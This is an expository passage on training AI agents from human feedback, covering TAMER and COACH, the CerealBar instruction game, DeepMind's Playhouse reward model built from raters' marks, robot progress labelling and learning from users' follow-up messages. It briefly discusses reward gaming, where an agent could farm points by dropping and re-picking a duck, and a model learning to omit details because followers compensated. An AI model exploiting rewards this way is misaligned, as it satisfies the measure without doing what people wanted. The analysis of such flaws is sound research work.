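Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual, and V(s) is the total it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. Suppose crossing the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest safe route 10. The detour then has an advantage of about 6 − 0 = 6 for a dog that nearly always crosses the green squares, but about 6 − 10 = −4 for one that nearly always takes the shortest safe route. TAMER would fit a single number to both reactions to the detour.

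The two readings led to different behaviour in a small wheeled robot. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to teach it to stay still near a pink ball, giving many approvals in quick succession. Later, they approved of its staying still with a single press. This was less approval than the robot's model predicted, so the model lowered its estimate for staying still, and the robot drove forward. Under COACH, any approval makes an action more likely. The trainer taught the robot five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, but only the three simpler ones with TAMER. However, the trainer was one of COACH's designers and used techniques that suited it, so this is weak evidence about how the two methods would compare if ordinary users did the training.

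People's standards also drift during training. *GUIDE* (2024) replaced single presses with a continuous rating, and Ji and Chen (2025) found in *Pref-GUIDE* that the same person often rated similar behaviour very differently at different times. They therefore compare ratings only within five-second windows, assuming that a person's standard hardly changes in that time, and treat small differences as ties. These comparisons train a reward model that provides feedback after the person leaves.

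### A game with written instructions

TAMER and COACH taught agents one task at a time, and the trainers could not tell the agent what they wanted. Training an agent to follow instructions is harder, because whether an action is right depends on the words the person has just used. Yoav Artzi's group at Cornell University has studied this problem with CerealBar, a game that Suhr, Yan and colleagues designed for the purpose in *Executing Instructions in Situated Collaborative Interactions* (2019).

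Two players, a *leader* and a *follower*, walk around a virtual landscape of trees, ponds and houses, picking up cards by stepping on them. Each card shows one, two or three copies of a coloured shape. The players earn a point and extra turns for each set of three cards that differ in colour, shape and number, such as one red square, two green hearts and three yellow stars. The leader sees the whole map but can take only a few steps per turn. The follower has more steps but sees only what is ahead, so the leader has to plan for both and type instructions to the follower, who cannot write back. In one recorded game, the leader told the follower to "head toward the yellow hearts, but don't pick them up yet".

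The game keeps score automatically, but the score is a poor measure of whether the follower understood an instruction. Completing a set usually takes several instructions and some steps by the leader, and the program has no record of which card the leader meant.

Suhr and Artzi (2022), in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, had an agent play the follower and gave the human leader the two buttons, which the leader could press at any time while the agent moved. The leader could also "reboot" the agent to stop it when it was about to do serious damage, and a reboot counted as disapproval. The first version of the agent learned by imitation from 8,790 instructions in recorded games between people. After that, the agent learned only between rounds of games. In each round, a fixed version played with people, and the researchers then trained a new version from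 scratch on the original recordings and all the feedback so far. The players knew that their instructions and presses would train later versions.

### Matching presses to actions

Credit assignment from button presses is difficult because people take time to react. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay between an event and a person's press at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, and a fast agent may have taken several more actions by then.

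TAMER divides the credit for each press among recent actions according to how likely each was to have prompted it. In one of Knox and Stone's tasks, the agent chose a new action about every 0.15 seconds, and they assumed any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If a press comes just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, because nobody could have reacted so quickly. The action before it gets 25% of the credit, and the two before that get 37.5% each. COACH instead starts a fixed number of steps back and gives gradually less credit to earlier actions.

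Suhr and Artzi used a simpler rule. Let tᵢ be the time at which action i starts, uⱼ the time of press j, and fⱼ its value, +1 for approval or −1 for disapproval. The reward for action i is

rᵢ = sgn Σ { fⱼ : tᵢ < uⱼ − 0.2 ≤ tᵢ₊₁ }.

The program moves each press back by 0.2 seconds and assigns it to the action under way at that moment. It adds up the presses for each action and uses only the sign of the total as the reward. Three approvals and one disapproval give a reward of +1, while one of each gives no reward.

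Many actions get no press. Each of these gets the reward of the next action that has one, if that action is among the next eight. Suppose a leader types "turn left and get the two green hearts", and the agent's first four actions start at 0, 1, 2 and 3 seconds. The leader presses approval at 1.1 seconds and disapproval at 2.7 seconds.

| Action | Start | Press, moved back 0.2 seconds | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
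| Turn left | 0 s | Approval at 0.9 s | +1 |
| Move forward | 1 s | None | −1, inherited from the next action |
| Turn right | 2 s | Disapproval at 2.5 s | −1 |
| Move forward | 3 s | None | None |

Without the correction for delay, the approval at 1.1 seconds would have gone to the first forward step. With it, that step inherits the disapproval of the right turn. This label may be wrong, since the leader may have been happy until the agent turned right. But leaders often wait a few steps before deciding that the agent is going the wrong way, and in those cases the disapproval should apply to the earlier steps too. The last action has no press and no later action to inherit from, so it is left out of the training data.

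The one exception to inheritance is disapproval given when the agent declares an instruction finished. Earlier actions do not inherit this disapproval, because the agent may have done everything right up to then and stopped too soon.

The researchers also added some rules based on the game. For example, if a leader approved of an action that completed an invalid set, the program discarded the approval as a mistake. These hand-written rules supplied part of the training signal, but most of it came from human feedback.

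Inheritance raised the share of actions with a reward from 63.1% to 82.2%. Suhr and Artzi checked 100 instructions by hand and found that about 7% of the rewards were wrong and that inheritance did not increase this figure. Their 0.2-second correction is at the short end of the range that MacGlashan and colleagues give, so some slow presses were probably still assigned to the wrong action.

### From rewards to a new policy

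After each round, training goes through the rewarded actions and adjusts the policy, written π(a | x, o) for action a, instruction x and observation o. The adjustment for one action is proportional to

c × r × ∇ log π(a | x, o).

The last factor is the direction of change in the network's weights that makes the action more probable. A reward of +1 moves the weights in that direction, and −1 moves them the opposite way. Apart from c, this is the same basic update as in COACH. The agent doesn't predict later rewards, so the update for each action uses only that action's own reward, which may be inherited.

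The factor c corrects for the fact that an older version of the agent may have chosen the action:

c = min(1, π_new / π_old).

π_old is the probability that the older version gave the action during the game, and π_new is its probability now, partway through training. Suppose the agent turned right with probability 0.5 and the leader disapproved. Once training has cut the probability to 0.05, c is 0.1, so the disapproval has a tenth of its original weight. Without this factor, the disapproval would keep lowering the action's probability even after it had become very unlikely. A few disapproved actions could then dominate the training, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit.

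For approved actions, the upper limit of 1 on c matters most. If an approved action's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the ratio is 1.6, but c stays at 1. Without the limit, training would give approved actions more weight as they became more probable, and the agent could memorise them. For the recorded games between people, c and r are always 1, so the formula becomes ordinary imitation learning.

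### Eleven rounds of play

The main experiment ran for 11 rounds, with 3,368 games and 46,573 instructions. To measure accuracy, paid workers watched animations of 800 instructions per round and judged whether the agent carried them out correctly. Instructions that ended in a reboot counted as failures. Accuracy rose from 66.7% in the first round to 82.1% in the last, and the average score rose from 3.3 points to 5.3. Most of the improvement came in the first six rounds, and Suhr and Artzi suspect that their small network then reached its limits. The agent was still a much weaker partner than a person, since pairs of people averaged 12.7 points in tests Suhr and colleagues ran in 2019.

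The players noticed the improvement. The share who agreed that the follower had completed all the tasks they gave it rose from 27.7% after the first round's games to 59.8% after the last round's. The whole experiment cost about $16,000, or 34 cents per instruction.

The presses are a rough test of the two readings. If people pressed strictly according to advantage, approval and disapproval would balance out, because an agent's actions are on average as good as its usual behaviour. Approval would also become rarer as good actions became routine. In CerealBar, the share of actions with approval rose from 44.9% to 60.3%, while the share with disapproval fell from 10.1% to 4.7%. This looks more like TAMER's reading, in which people keep approving of good actions. But players had to give feedback on at least three quarters of their instructions to stay in the better-paid group, so some may have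 pressed approval when they would otherwise have pressed nothing.

### How much the players had changed

Better accuracy does not prove that the agent improved, because the same people played in many rounds and may have learned to write instructions that it could follow. To measure this, Suhr and Artzi ran the first version of the agent alongside the final version after the last round. Players were assigned to one or the other at random, without being told which, and played 571 games.

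The first version now reached 70.4%, up from 66.7% when it was new. It had not changed, so the extra 3.7 points must have come from the players adapting. The final version reached 83.6% in the same test. The players' adaptation therefore accounted for 3.7 of the total gain of 16.9 points, or roughly 20%, and training accounted for the other 13.2.

This is a good design, and without it the study would have overstated the agent's improvement. It still may not account for all of the players' adaptation. By the end, the players had spent several rounds with later versions of the agent. If they had picked up habits that suited those versions, the comparison would count the benefit as an improvement in the agent. The agent may also have learned the habits of this group of 108 workers, from mostly English-speaking places. Testing the final version with newcomers would show how well its learning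 carries over to other people.

### Which parts of the feedback mattered

In a second experiment, Suhr and Artzi compared five versions of the training process over five rounds, with 200 games per version in each round. Letting actions inherit rewards made little difference. Accuracy in the third round was 80.3% with it and 78.1% without it, but the simpler version soon caught up.

Disapproval mattered more. One version of the training discarded every negative press and reboot, although players could still use them. Its accuracy in the fourth round was 76.8%, compared with 81.0% for the full method. Approval can only strengthen what the agent already does, whereas disapproval also shows it which habits to drop.

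Another version began with only a quarter of the recorded instructions. Its accuracy started at 34.8%, about half the others' 70.6%, and rose to 64.2% in five rounds. So even a poor agent can learn from button presses, but players rated only 2% of its first-round games positively.

The last version learned only from demonstrations. After each round, the researchers gave it as many additional recorded games between people as the other versions had played. It improved about as much as the version that learned from presses, though there were only enough recordings for three rounds. In this game, a press was roughly as informative as a demonstration and easier to collect, because it needed one person instead of two. But there was no clear evidence that live feedback taught the agent anything it could not have learned from the recordings.

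### Why the instructions did not get shorter

People in reference games shorten their descriptions as they settle on names, but CerealBar leaders' instructions to the agent stayed at an average of 8.6 tokens (words or pieces of words) throughout the 11 rounds.

The players may still have formed conventions. Effenberger, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Language Change in Collaborative Instruction Following*, studied 795 CerealBar games between people and found that instructions grew from 11.9 tokens to 14.1 as the players gained experience. In a reference game, each message identifies one item, so the speaker can save effort only by using fewer words. A CerealBar leader can also save effort by asking for more at once, such as telling the follower to take one card, turn around and fetch another. As leaders came to trust their followers, they put more tasks into each instruction.

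Leaders did the opposite with the agent. The share of instructions that mentioned more than one card fell from 6.5% to 3.7%, while the share that mentioned exactly one rose from 81.5% to 88.7%. Suhr and Artzi suggest that leaders avoided longer requests because the agent often got them wrong, and one mistake could spoil the steps that followed. But leaders left more of the walking to the agent over time, so they came to rely on it for simple tasks.

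CerealBar also gives players little reason to invent names, since a card with two green hearts is easy to describe. Effenberger and colleagues found no sign of private expressions even between people. The agent could not have learned a new name during a game, because it read each instruction without a record of earlier ones and its weights changed only between rounds. If a leader had started to call a corner of the map "home", the agent could have learned the name only through later retraining, and would then have used it with every player. In terms of the six traits of symbolic behaviour, the presses made the agent more receptive to ordinary English, but the experiment could not show whether they would help it form a convention with a particular partner.

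### When the agent writes the instructions

A year earlier, *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior* (Kojima, Suhr and Artzi, 2021) had reversed the roles, making the agent the leader and a person the follower. An ordinary program planned which cards each player should take, and a neural network put the person's part into words. The person could not see the plan. After following an instruction, they answered two yes-or-no questions about whether they had been able to follow it correctly and whether it was well written, but the most useful feedback was the path they had taken.

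Suppose the plan was for the person to fetch the three red stars, but the network wrote "turn left and get the red square". The person turns left, takes the red square and answers yes to both questions. The instruction failed to convey the plan, but it was a good way to ask for the red square, so the program stores it as a correct instruction for the path the person took. If the person had gone to the red stars, the program would also have stored it as a correct instruction for the original plan. If they had answered no to either question, the program would have stored it as a bad instruction for the original plan.

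Kojima and colleagues' method makes better use of mistakes than the waiter and cook in Lewis's signalling game, who learn nothing from a wrong drink. It is like a waiter who shows blue for tea, gets coffee, and concludes that blue is the card for coffee. This works only if the cook already has a settled code, as English-speaking followers do. The follower's reaction then shows what the words mean to them, which is more informative than knowing only whether the reaction was right or wrong.

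Over 14 rounds and 27,031 instructions, the share of instructions that led people to carry out the plan rose from 44.7% to 79.3%, and the average score rose from 4.5 points to 10.4. Plans with three cards remained difficult, though success on them rose from 1.6% to 32.9%.

Kojima and colleagues also brought back their first model in the last round, where its success rate was 45.1%, about the same as the original 44.8%. So in this study the followers' adaptation explains none of the gain. The later study probably differs because the roles changed. A leader can try another wording when the agent misunderstands, whereas a follower has to work with whatever the agent writes. The researchers also gave the first model as many training steps as the final one without any new data, and it reached only 49.6%.

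To test how much the two questions mattered, they trained one version without the answers, using only whether the person had carried out the plan. It improved about as much as the full method, although people were less likely to say that its instructions had been correct. An agent can therefore learn to use words better from what people do next, without asking them to rate anything. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) later applied the same idea to what people say next.

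The model's sentences also got shorter and its vocabulary shrank, partly because it made fewer mistakes, such as mentioning landmarks that weren't there, but also because it left out landmarks that people needed. Vague instructions rose from 8% to 26% of faulty instructions, but only from about 5% to 7% of all instructions, because faulty instructions became much rarer overall.

Kojima and colleagues compare the shortening to what people do in reference games, but this model had no memory of its earlier instructions and wrote in the same clipped way to everyone. The researchers suggest that when details were missing, followers explored until they found the right card. The program then counted the instruction as a success, so training encouraged the model to keep omitting those details.

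## Learning a reward from people's marks on recorded interactions

The CerealBar agents only had to walk around and pick up cards. Between 2020 and 2022, a DeepMind team tried to train agents to carry out almost any simple request a person might make in a virtual house. Adam Santoro worked on both these agents and *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence*, and the project followed that paper's plan of using recordings of people first and human feedback afterwards. According to DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022), the team gathered more than 25 years' worth of interactions with hundreds of people.

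People interacted with the agents live, both to produce data and in the final tests. But the feedback that trained the agents came from raters who watched recordings afterwards, so it was not live in the strict sense.

### Copying pairs of people

The team's virtual house, the Playhouse, has rooms such as a living room, a pantry and a bathroom. A program rearranges the rooms, furniture and toys for every session. One player, the *setter*, types requests and questions, and the other, the *solver*, carries out the requests and answers the questions.

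*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* used a smaller version and recorded 610,608 episodes between people, each up to two minutes long. An agent that only copied the solvers succeeded in 20% of the episodes that raters watched, while people succeeded in more than 90%. The best agent succeeded in 57% of them, and in 59% of live interactions. Part of its training used rewards from a network that had learned to tell recordings of people from recordings of the agent. The reward was higher when the agent's behaviour looked more like a person's. Such a reward needs no human judgements, but it can't distinguish good human behaviour from bad, so it doesn't discourage the agent from copying the spelling mistakes, clumsiness and lapses of attention in the recordings.

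A year later, the team had recorded nearly three years of play in the full Playhouse, with 778,808 different requests and questions. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes an agent that learned from these recordings without any reward. It succeeded in more than 70% of live interactions, which was 75% of people's success rate.

This agent could also learn new words from additional recordings. At first, it could not follow a request to "clear" a table or shelf, but about one hour of recordings of people removing everything from such surfaces brought it close to its best performance. For a new object, a drum, it needed less than 12 hours of recordings. It learned both words from a fixed dataset, without anyone reacting to what it did.

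### Comparing two moments of one episode

To get beyond imitation, the team needed people to judge the agent's own behaviour. With a language model, researchers can show someone two replies to the same message and ask which is better, but this is harder in the Playhouse. If one setter asks for a row of yellow fruit and another asks about the colour of a chest, there may be no sensible way to say which episode went better. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* likens this to comparing apples with oranges. Researchers could start two episodes from exactly the same position, but long interactions soon diverge, and with a real robot someone would have to put every object back.

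The team therefore had raters compare moments within a single episode. Raters watched a recording from the solver's viewpoint and marked the moments when the solver made clear progress or a clear mistake. If the request was to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, they gave positive marks when the solver picked up the duck, entered the bedroom and put it on the shelf. They gave negative marks if the solver picked up something else or wandered into the wrong room. They also marked whether each thing the solver said was relevant and correct.

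Raters made 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. Some recordings showed two people working together. In others, a second person watched the agent and took over when it failed, so raters saw both its mistakes and the person's corrections.

Raters could move backwards and forwards through a recording to put each mark in the right place, which avoids much of the guesswork about reaction times that live button presses require. But a rater who was not part of the conversation has to judge a request by what it would mean to most people, so they have no reason to object to a mix-up like the one between the red aeroplane and the blue keyboard. Most episodes also had only one rater, although people often disagree. In the 2020 study, about 88% of individual verdicts on human solvers matched the majority verdict.

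Whereas TAMER and COACH treat a button press as feedback on an action, the DeepMind team read a mark as a comparison between the situations before and after it. Their *inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model* adapts a method for turning comparisons into scores that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. A neural network assigns a number U(t), the *utility*, to the recording up to time t. The probability that a rater prefers one moment to another is σ of the difference between their utilities, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

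L = −ln σ(U(preferred moment) − U(other moment)).

If there are only positive marks between two moments, the later one counts as preferred, and if there are only negative marks, the earlier one does. In both cases, the loss is 0.69 when the model gives the two moments the same utility, 0.13 when the preferred moment's utility is higher by 2, and 2.13 when it is lower by 2. If there are no marks between the moments, the loss is C(U(t₂) − U(t₁))², where the constant C sets how strongly training discourages changes in utility that no rater marked.

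The program skips any pair of moments with both kinds of mark between them. If the agent picks up the duck and then drops it behind a sofa, the model learns from this episode that holding the duck is better than what came before and what came after. It has to learn from other episodes whether a duck behind the sofa is better or worse than a duck in its original place.

The team also created false examples. In about a third of the episodes, they swapped either the setter's request or the solver's words with those from another episode, which nearly always made the behaviour wrong for the conversation. This helps the model learn that the same action can be right after one request and wrong after another. When the researchers replaced the correct answers in one recording with wrong ones, the model gave those answers negative rewards, penalising plausible mistakes less than nonsense.

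### From utility to reward

At each step, the agent's reward is the change in utility:

r(t) = U(t + 1) − U(t).

Over an episode that runs from time 0 to time T, the rewards add up to

[U(1) − U(0)] + [U(2) − U(1)] + … + [U(T) − U(T − 1)] = U(T) − U(0).

Every utility between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel. The table shows this with invented utilities for the duck request.

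| Event | Utility afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Setter makes the request | 0 | – |
| Agent picks up the duck | 2 | +2 |
| Agent drops it in the hall | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Agent picks it up again | 2 | +1.5 |
| Agent puts it on the shelf | 3.5 | +1.5 |

The total is 3.5, the same as if the agent had never dropped the duck. If the agent earned a point for each pick-up, it could collect more points by repeatedly dropping the duck and picking it up. Here, doing so gains nothing, provided the model gives the second pick-up no higher utility than the first.

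The team also tried training a reward model to predict the marks themselves, and used its predictions directly as rewards. Agents trained this way did better than agents that only imitated, but significantly worse than those trained on changes in utility.

### Practising with a recorded partner

Reinforcement learning takes many attempts, and the team considered it too unstable and inefficient to run during live interactions. They used *setter-replay* instead. A program recreates the house as it was at the start of a recorded episode and replays everything the human setter did and typed, while the agent acts freely as the solver. The reward model scores what the agent does, and the agent also continues to imitate recordings of people.

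The recorded setter cannot respond to the agent. If the agent asks whether the setter means the white ball or the red one, it gets no answer, even though the guidance for raters gave this question as an example of good behaviour. If the original solver made a mistake and the setter typed a correction, the new agent receives the correction even if it did everything right. An agent can learn to understand requests under these conditions, but it can't learn to hold a conversation that depends on the other person's replies. It also can't agree on a new name with a partner.

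To try to get round this, the researchers trained another agent to imitate human setters and let new solvers practise with it. These solvers did as well in live tests as those trained with setter-replay, but worse on difficult recorded requests. The researchers suggested that useful artificial setters have to give varied requests that make sense and can be carried out, which is hard.

### Results with people

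Live tests are slow and expensive, so the team also developed a substitute, the Standardised Test Suite, described in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022). A program replays a recorded interaction up to a chosen point, for example when the setter has just asked the solver to touch a candle with a pillow. The agent then takes control, and raters watch what it does and mark it as a success or a failure.

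The suite ranked DeepMind's agents in much the same order as live tests did, with a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation with live tests was only 0.64 for scripted tests and 0.46 for a measure of how well each agent predicted human actions. But the setter does nothing after the agent takes over, so the suite, like setter-replay, leaves out back-and-forth conversation.

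In live tests, the agent trained on people's marks succeeded in 89% of interactions. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports this as 92% of the human success rate in some places and 93% in others, which implies a human rate of about 96%. The agent succeeded more often and took less time than one trained only by imitation.

The agent trained using people's marks also did better than an imitation-only agent with more than twice as many weights (165 million against 71 million), on both scripted tests and the Standardised Test Suite. The marks therefore helped more than this increase in network size did.

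*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* notes that people tend to give somewhat easier requests to weaker agents, so the live tests probably understate how much better the new agent was than its predecessor. The tests may also exaggerate how close it came to people, if setters made harder requests when they knew their partner was human.

### Scripted rewards and real requests

The most important comparison was with an agent trained on scripted rewards. The team had written six scripted tasks: going to an object, lifting one, putting one next to another, naming a colour, counting objects, and saying whether something was there. A program filled in each request from a template and checked the result.

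The agent trained on scripted rewards did well on the six scripted tasks, but raters judged that it did poorly on 162 requests from recorded sessions in which setters had been trying to challenge an agent. The agent trained on people's marks had never received a scripted reward, yet it beat the imitation-only agent on all six tasks and succeeded about twice as often at putting one object next to another.

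The 2021 study had already shown some ways scripts go wrong. An agent might correctly describe an object as "light blue", "cyan" or "sky blue", so the programmer has to anticipate every acceptable answer. A script for lifting needs a minimum height, but a sensible height for a toy may not suit a table. Correcting the counting script changed agents' scores by up to 30%. In the 2020 study, even people did not get perfect scores on scripted tasks, partly because their judgment of when a task was finished differed from the script's criterion.

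These results are good evidence for the weak reading of "cannot be programmed a priori", which is that nobody can write the reward by hand. However, the two agents also differed in their practice. The first practised on six kinds of request with fixed wording, while the second practised on a huge variety of requests in people's own words. The narrow practice might explain much of the first agent's poor result. The team could have tested this by training a third agent on the same six kinds of request, with rewards from the model trained on people's marks.

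The narrow practice also results from using scripts, because no programmer could write a check for each of the 778,808 requests in the Playhouse recordings. But the comparison doesn't support the strong reading that agents need live reactions, because both agents practised without a live partner and the marks that caused the difference between them came from people watching recordings.

### Two rounds of building towers

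A reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what its raters have seen. As an agent improves, it starts doing things that no one has marked, so its developers may need to collect new marks. The DeepMind team tried this further collection with requests to build towers, where setters could choose which objects to use and where to build.

DeepMind first collected 55,000 episodes with the imitation-only agent, had raters mark them, and trained a reward model and a new agent. It then collected another 66,000 episodes with the new agent and repeated the process. The success rates DeepMind gives for the agents come from a special version of the Standardised Test Suite.

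| Solver | Success at building towers |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 28% |
| After one round of marks | 57% |
| After two rounds of marks | 72% |
| People | 61% |

The second round clearly helped, but it is hard to say why, because the new marks were on-policy data and also more than doubled the number of marked episodes. Another 66,000 episodes with the old agent might have produced some of the same improvement.

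The tower-building agent did better than the average player, but perhaps not better than a practised one. On the original test suite, the average person succeeded about 73% of the time, while experts came close to 100%. Some people were clumsy with the controls, and some raters failed others for trivial mistakes.

### Smaller gains in speech

The marks improved the agents' actions more than their words, and the training settings may be partly responsible. Reinforcement learning had half the weight of imitation for movement, but only one fiftieth for speech. The agents' speech therefore probably still depended mainly on copying people, though these weights are not an exact measure of influence. A further penalty discouraged the agents from changing when they spoke, so the small gains in speech don't show that people's marks are a poor way to teach it.

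The team also worried that the marks would make agents short-sighted. Raters find it easier to judge whether the last few seconds went well than whether an action will pay off later. Suppose an agent has built a tower on a wobbly base. It should take the tower down and start again, but if raters have often given negative marks for removing blocks, the agent may leave the tower as it is. The training settings could make this worse, because a reward counts 4% less for each step it lies in the future, so a reward 17 steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one. The researchers suggested collecting judgements of longer stretches of interaction, but this would give the agent fewer rewards to learn from.

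### Later agents and robots

*SIMA 2* (2025), by the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind, describes a later agent that relies much more on automatic rewards. The agent is based on the company's Gemini model, plays video games and was trained partly in the Playhouse. It first imitated recordings of people, then practised on tasks that a program could check. In new games, Gemini set tasks and provided rewards. The researchers still used people's judgements of recordings to evaluate agents and calibrate reward models. SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and nearly as often as people, including on tasks that only human raters could judge.

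An agent can evidently practise with scripted rewards and still do well by human standards, which complicates the 2022 result. The results probably differ because Gemini had already learned ordinary English from a vast amount of human writing, while the 2022 agents learned theirs in the Playhouse. Scripted rewards may work better when an agent already understands what people usually mean.

Robotics researchers have adopted a method similar to DeepMind's comparison of moments. In *ARM*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had people label pairs of moments in a recording as progressing, regressing or stagnant. A model trained on these labels then labelled more recordings. The robot imitated the recordings, giving more weight to the stretches that made the most progress and little or none to those that went backwards. It succeeded in 99.4% of attempts to take a towel from a pile, fold it and put it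 in a box. This shows how well such labels can teach a physical skill, but it is little evidence about learning language, because the robot had only one task.

People also find this kind of labelling easier than giving scores. For *Grana* (2026), 12 people annotated 100 robot recordings in several ways. Scoring progress numerically took 2.6 minutes per minute of video, and reviewers accepted 76% of the results. Marking the boundaries between subtasks and the quality of the robot's actions took 1.5 minutes, and reviewers accepted 90%.

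Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 reward models on videos of real robots and found that scores during a task followed how far the recording had run more closely than what the robot had achieved. One model that compares pairs of moments missed more than half of the cases in which the robot lost progress it had made. DeepMind's model may have been open to the same problem, because most marks in a successful episode are positive and a utility that rose with time would fit many of the comparisons. Negative marks and the penalty for unmarked changes would have reduced this risk.

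Real setbacks help teach a model the difference, and people often reveal them by stepping in. When a second person took over from a failing agent in the Playhouse, a rater still had to watch the recording and mark what had gone wrong. *ProgressFlip* (2026) treats such interventions as signs of failure and recovery, so nobody has to mark them by hand. This is closer to live feedback because the training signal comes from someone reacting to the robot while it works.

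## Learning from what users say next

People who chat with a language model give unrequested feedback when they complain about an answer or ask for a change, just as a person does by taking over from a failing robot. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or NO answer. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user writes back, "I said YES or NO only." This message shows which part of the answer was wrong, while a thumbs-down, like those OpenAI used in training GPT-4o, would show only that something was wrong.

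Users often follow up with feedback. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations between people and ChatGPT. Users tried again with new feedback in about 36% of the messages after the opening request, and expressed praise in fewer than 2%. In most of the rest, they moved on to something new. After the fifth turn, users were trying again with feedback in 83% of messages, probably in part because satisfied users had already left.

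A lesson from a follow-up message can be stored in three places. The message enters the model's context, so the next answer can be a bare "YES", but this effect ends with the conversation. A program can also write a note, such as "this user wants one-word answers", in a *memory*, a store of text outside the neural network, and copy the note into the context of later conversations. Developers can also use the message to change the model's weights, which changes the model's behavior for everyone who uses those weights, even with no reminder in its context.

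### Scoring an answer in hindsight

Kleine Buening and colleagues' method uses a user's follow-up message to update the model's weights. It starts with the conversation so far, *x*, the model's answer, *y*, and the user's next message, *o*. A program first records the probability the model assigned to each word of *y* when the prompt contained only *x*. It then adds *o* to the prompt, with a note that this is a future message from the user and should guide the answer. The model recomputes the probability of each word of *y* under the new prompt, without writing a new answer.

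The score of word *i* is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

Aᵢ = ln [π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier words) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier words)].

A word's score is positive if the follow-up makes the word more probable and negative if it makes the word less probable. The table works through the example with invented probabilities. It counts the comma as a separate word, as language models do.

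| Word | Probability before the follow-up | Probability with the follow-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.13 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

The comma gets nearly all the blame because the answer should have ended before it. "Water" gets little because it is still a natural next word after the comma. CerealBar needed a fixed rule to spread a leader's disapproval over the agent's last few steps, whereas here credit assignment depends on how the model itself interprets the complaint.

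Training then changes the weights in proportion to Aᵢ × ∇ log π(yᵢ | x, earlier words). This is the CerealBar update, except that the score replaces the reward of +1 or −1 and there is no correction for older versions of the agent. Afterwards, the model is less likely to produce the comma even when the context contains no complaint. Training one model to match another's probabilities is called *distillation*. This method is *self-distillation* because it trains the model without the follow-up to match the same model's probabilities with the follow-up.

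The method doesn't need anyone to separate complaints from other messages. When a user who had asked for an email then asked for 27 × 4, the scores for the email were close to zero. But the method can treat a new request as criticism. When another user asked for a formal version of a draft, words such as "Hey" and "Just" got strongly negative scores. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe this as teaching the model to write work emails more formally. That may suit this user, but someone else might have liked the friendly draft, and even this user may have wanted both versions.

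### Results from recorded conversations

The main experiment used 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a part of WildChat that other researchers had selected because the users' messages contained signs of feedback. These conversations included about 50,000 answers that were followed by another message from the user. The table shows the results for the versions of Qwen3, an open model, with 4 billion and 8 billion weights. The last column is for the larger version trained on the same number of randomly chosen WildChat conversations.

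| Test | 4B before | 4B after | 8B before | 8B after | 8B, random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 37.9 | 46.1 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Explicit instructions (IFEval) | 81.9 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard maths and coding prompts (Arena-Hard) | 9.0 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 8.0 | 7.9 | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 58.1 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

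The 8B model improved on every test when it learned from the selected conversations. The 4B model made the largest single gain, on general requests, but lost 1.2 points on hard prompts, about an eighth of its score. Two versions of another model, Olmo 3, improved by less than two points on any test. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the method works best when a model can reliably interpret the follow-ups, since a model that misunderstands a complaint will penalize the wrong words.

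Training the 4B model to imitate ChatGPT's recorded answers lowered its score on general requests from 37.9 to 18.9, so the gains did not come from copying ChatGPT. Many of the answers came from older models, and users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

The people in these logs were reacting live to ChatGPT, so Qwen3 learned from a fixed dataset of reactions to another model's answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues used only simulated users to test learning from reactions to the model's own answers. One simulated user wanted concise, casual answers that a beginner could follow. A judge preferred the trained 4B model's answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% of the time after 200. When the researchers reversed a user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed its style too.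 But Qwen3-8B played both the user and the judge, and it had instructions to comment only on style, whereas real people are less consistent and complain about many things at once.

### The claim about hidden reward

Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue that, under idealised assumptions, their method increases the user's *hidden reward*, meaning how much the user really values an answer. They assume first that people choose their next message according to what they gain from it:

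p(o | x, y) ∝ p(o | x) × exp(r(x, y, o)).

Here p(o | x) is how probable the message would be if the answer were left out of account, and r(x, y, o) is the user's reward when answer *y* leads to message *o*. The second assumption is that the model treats the follow-up as evidence and revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for doing so:

π(y | x, o) ∝ π(y | x) × p(o | x, y).

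Under these assumptions, the average score of a whole answer, over the messages the user might send, is r(x, y) − ln Z(x, y). Here r(x, y) is the user's average reward from the answer, and Z(x, y) is the average of exp(r(x, y, o)) over the messages the user might send if the answer made no difference.

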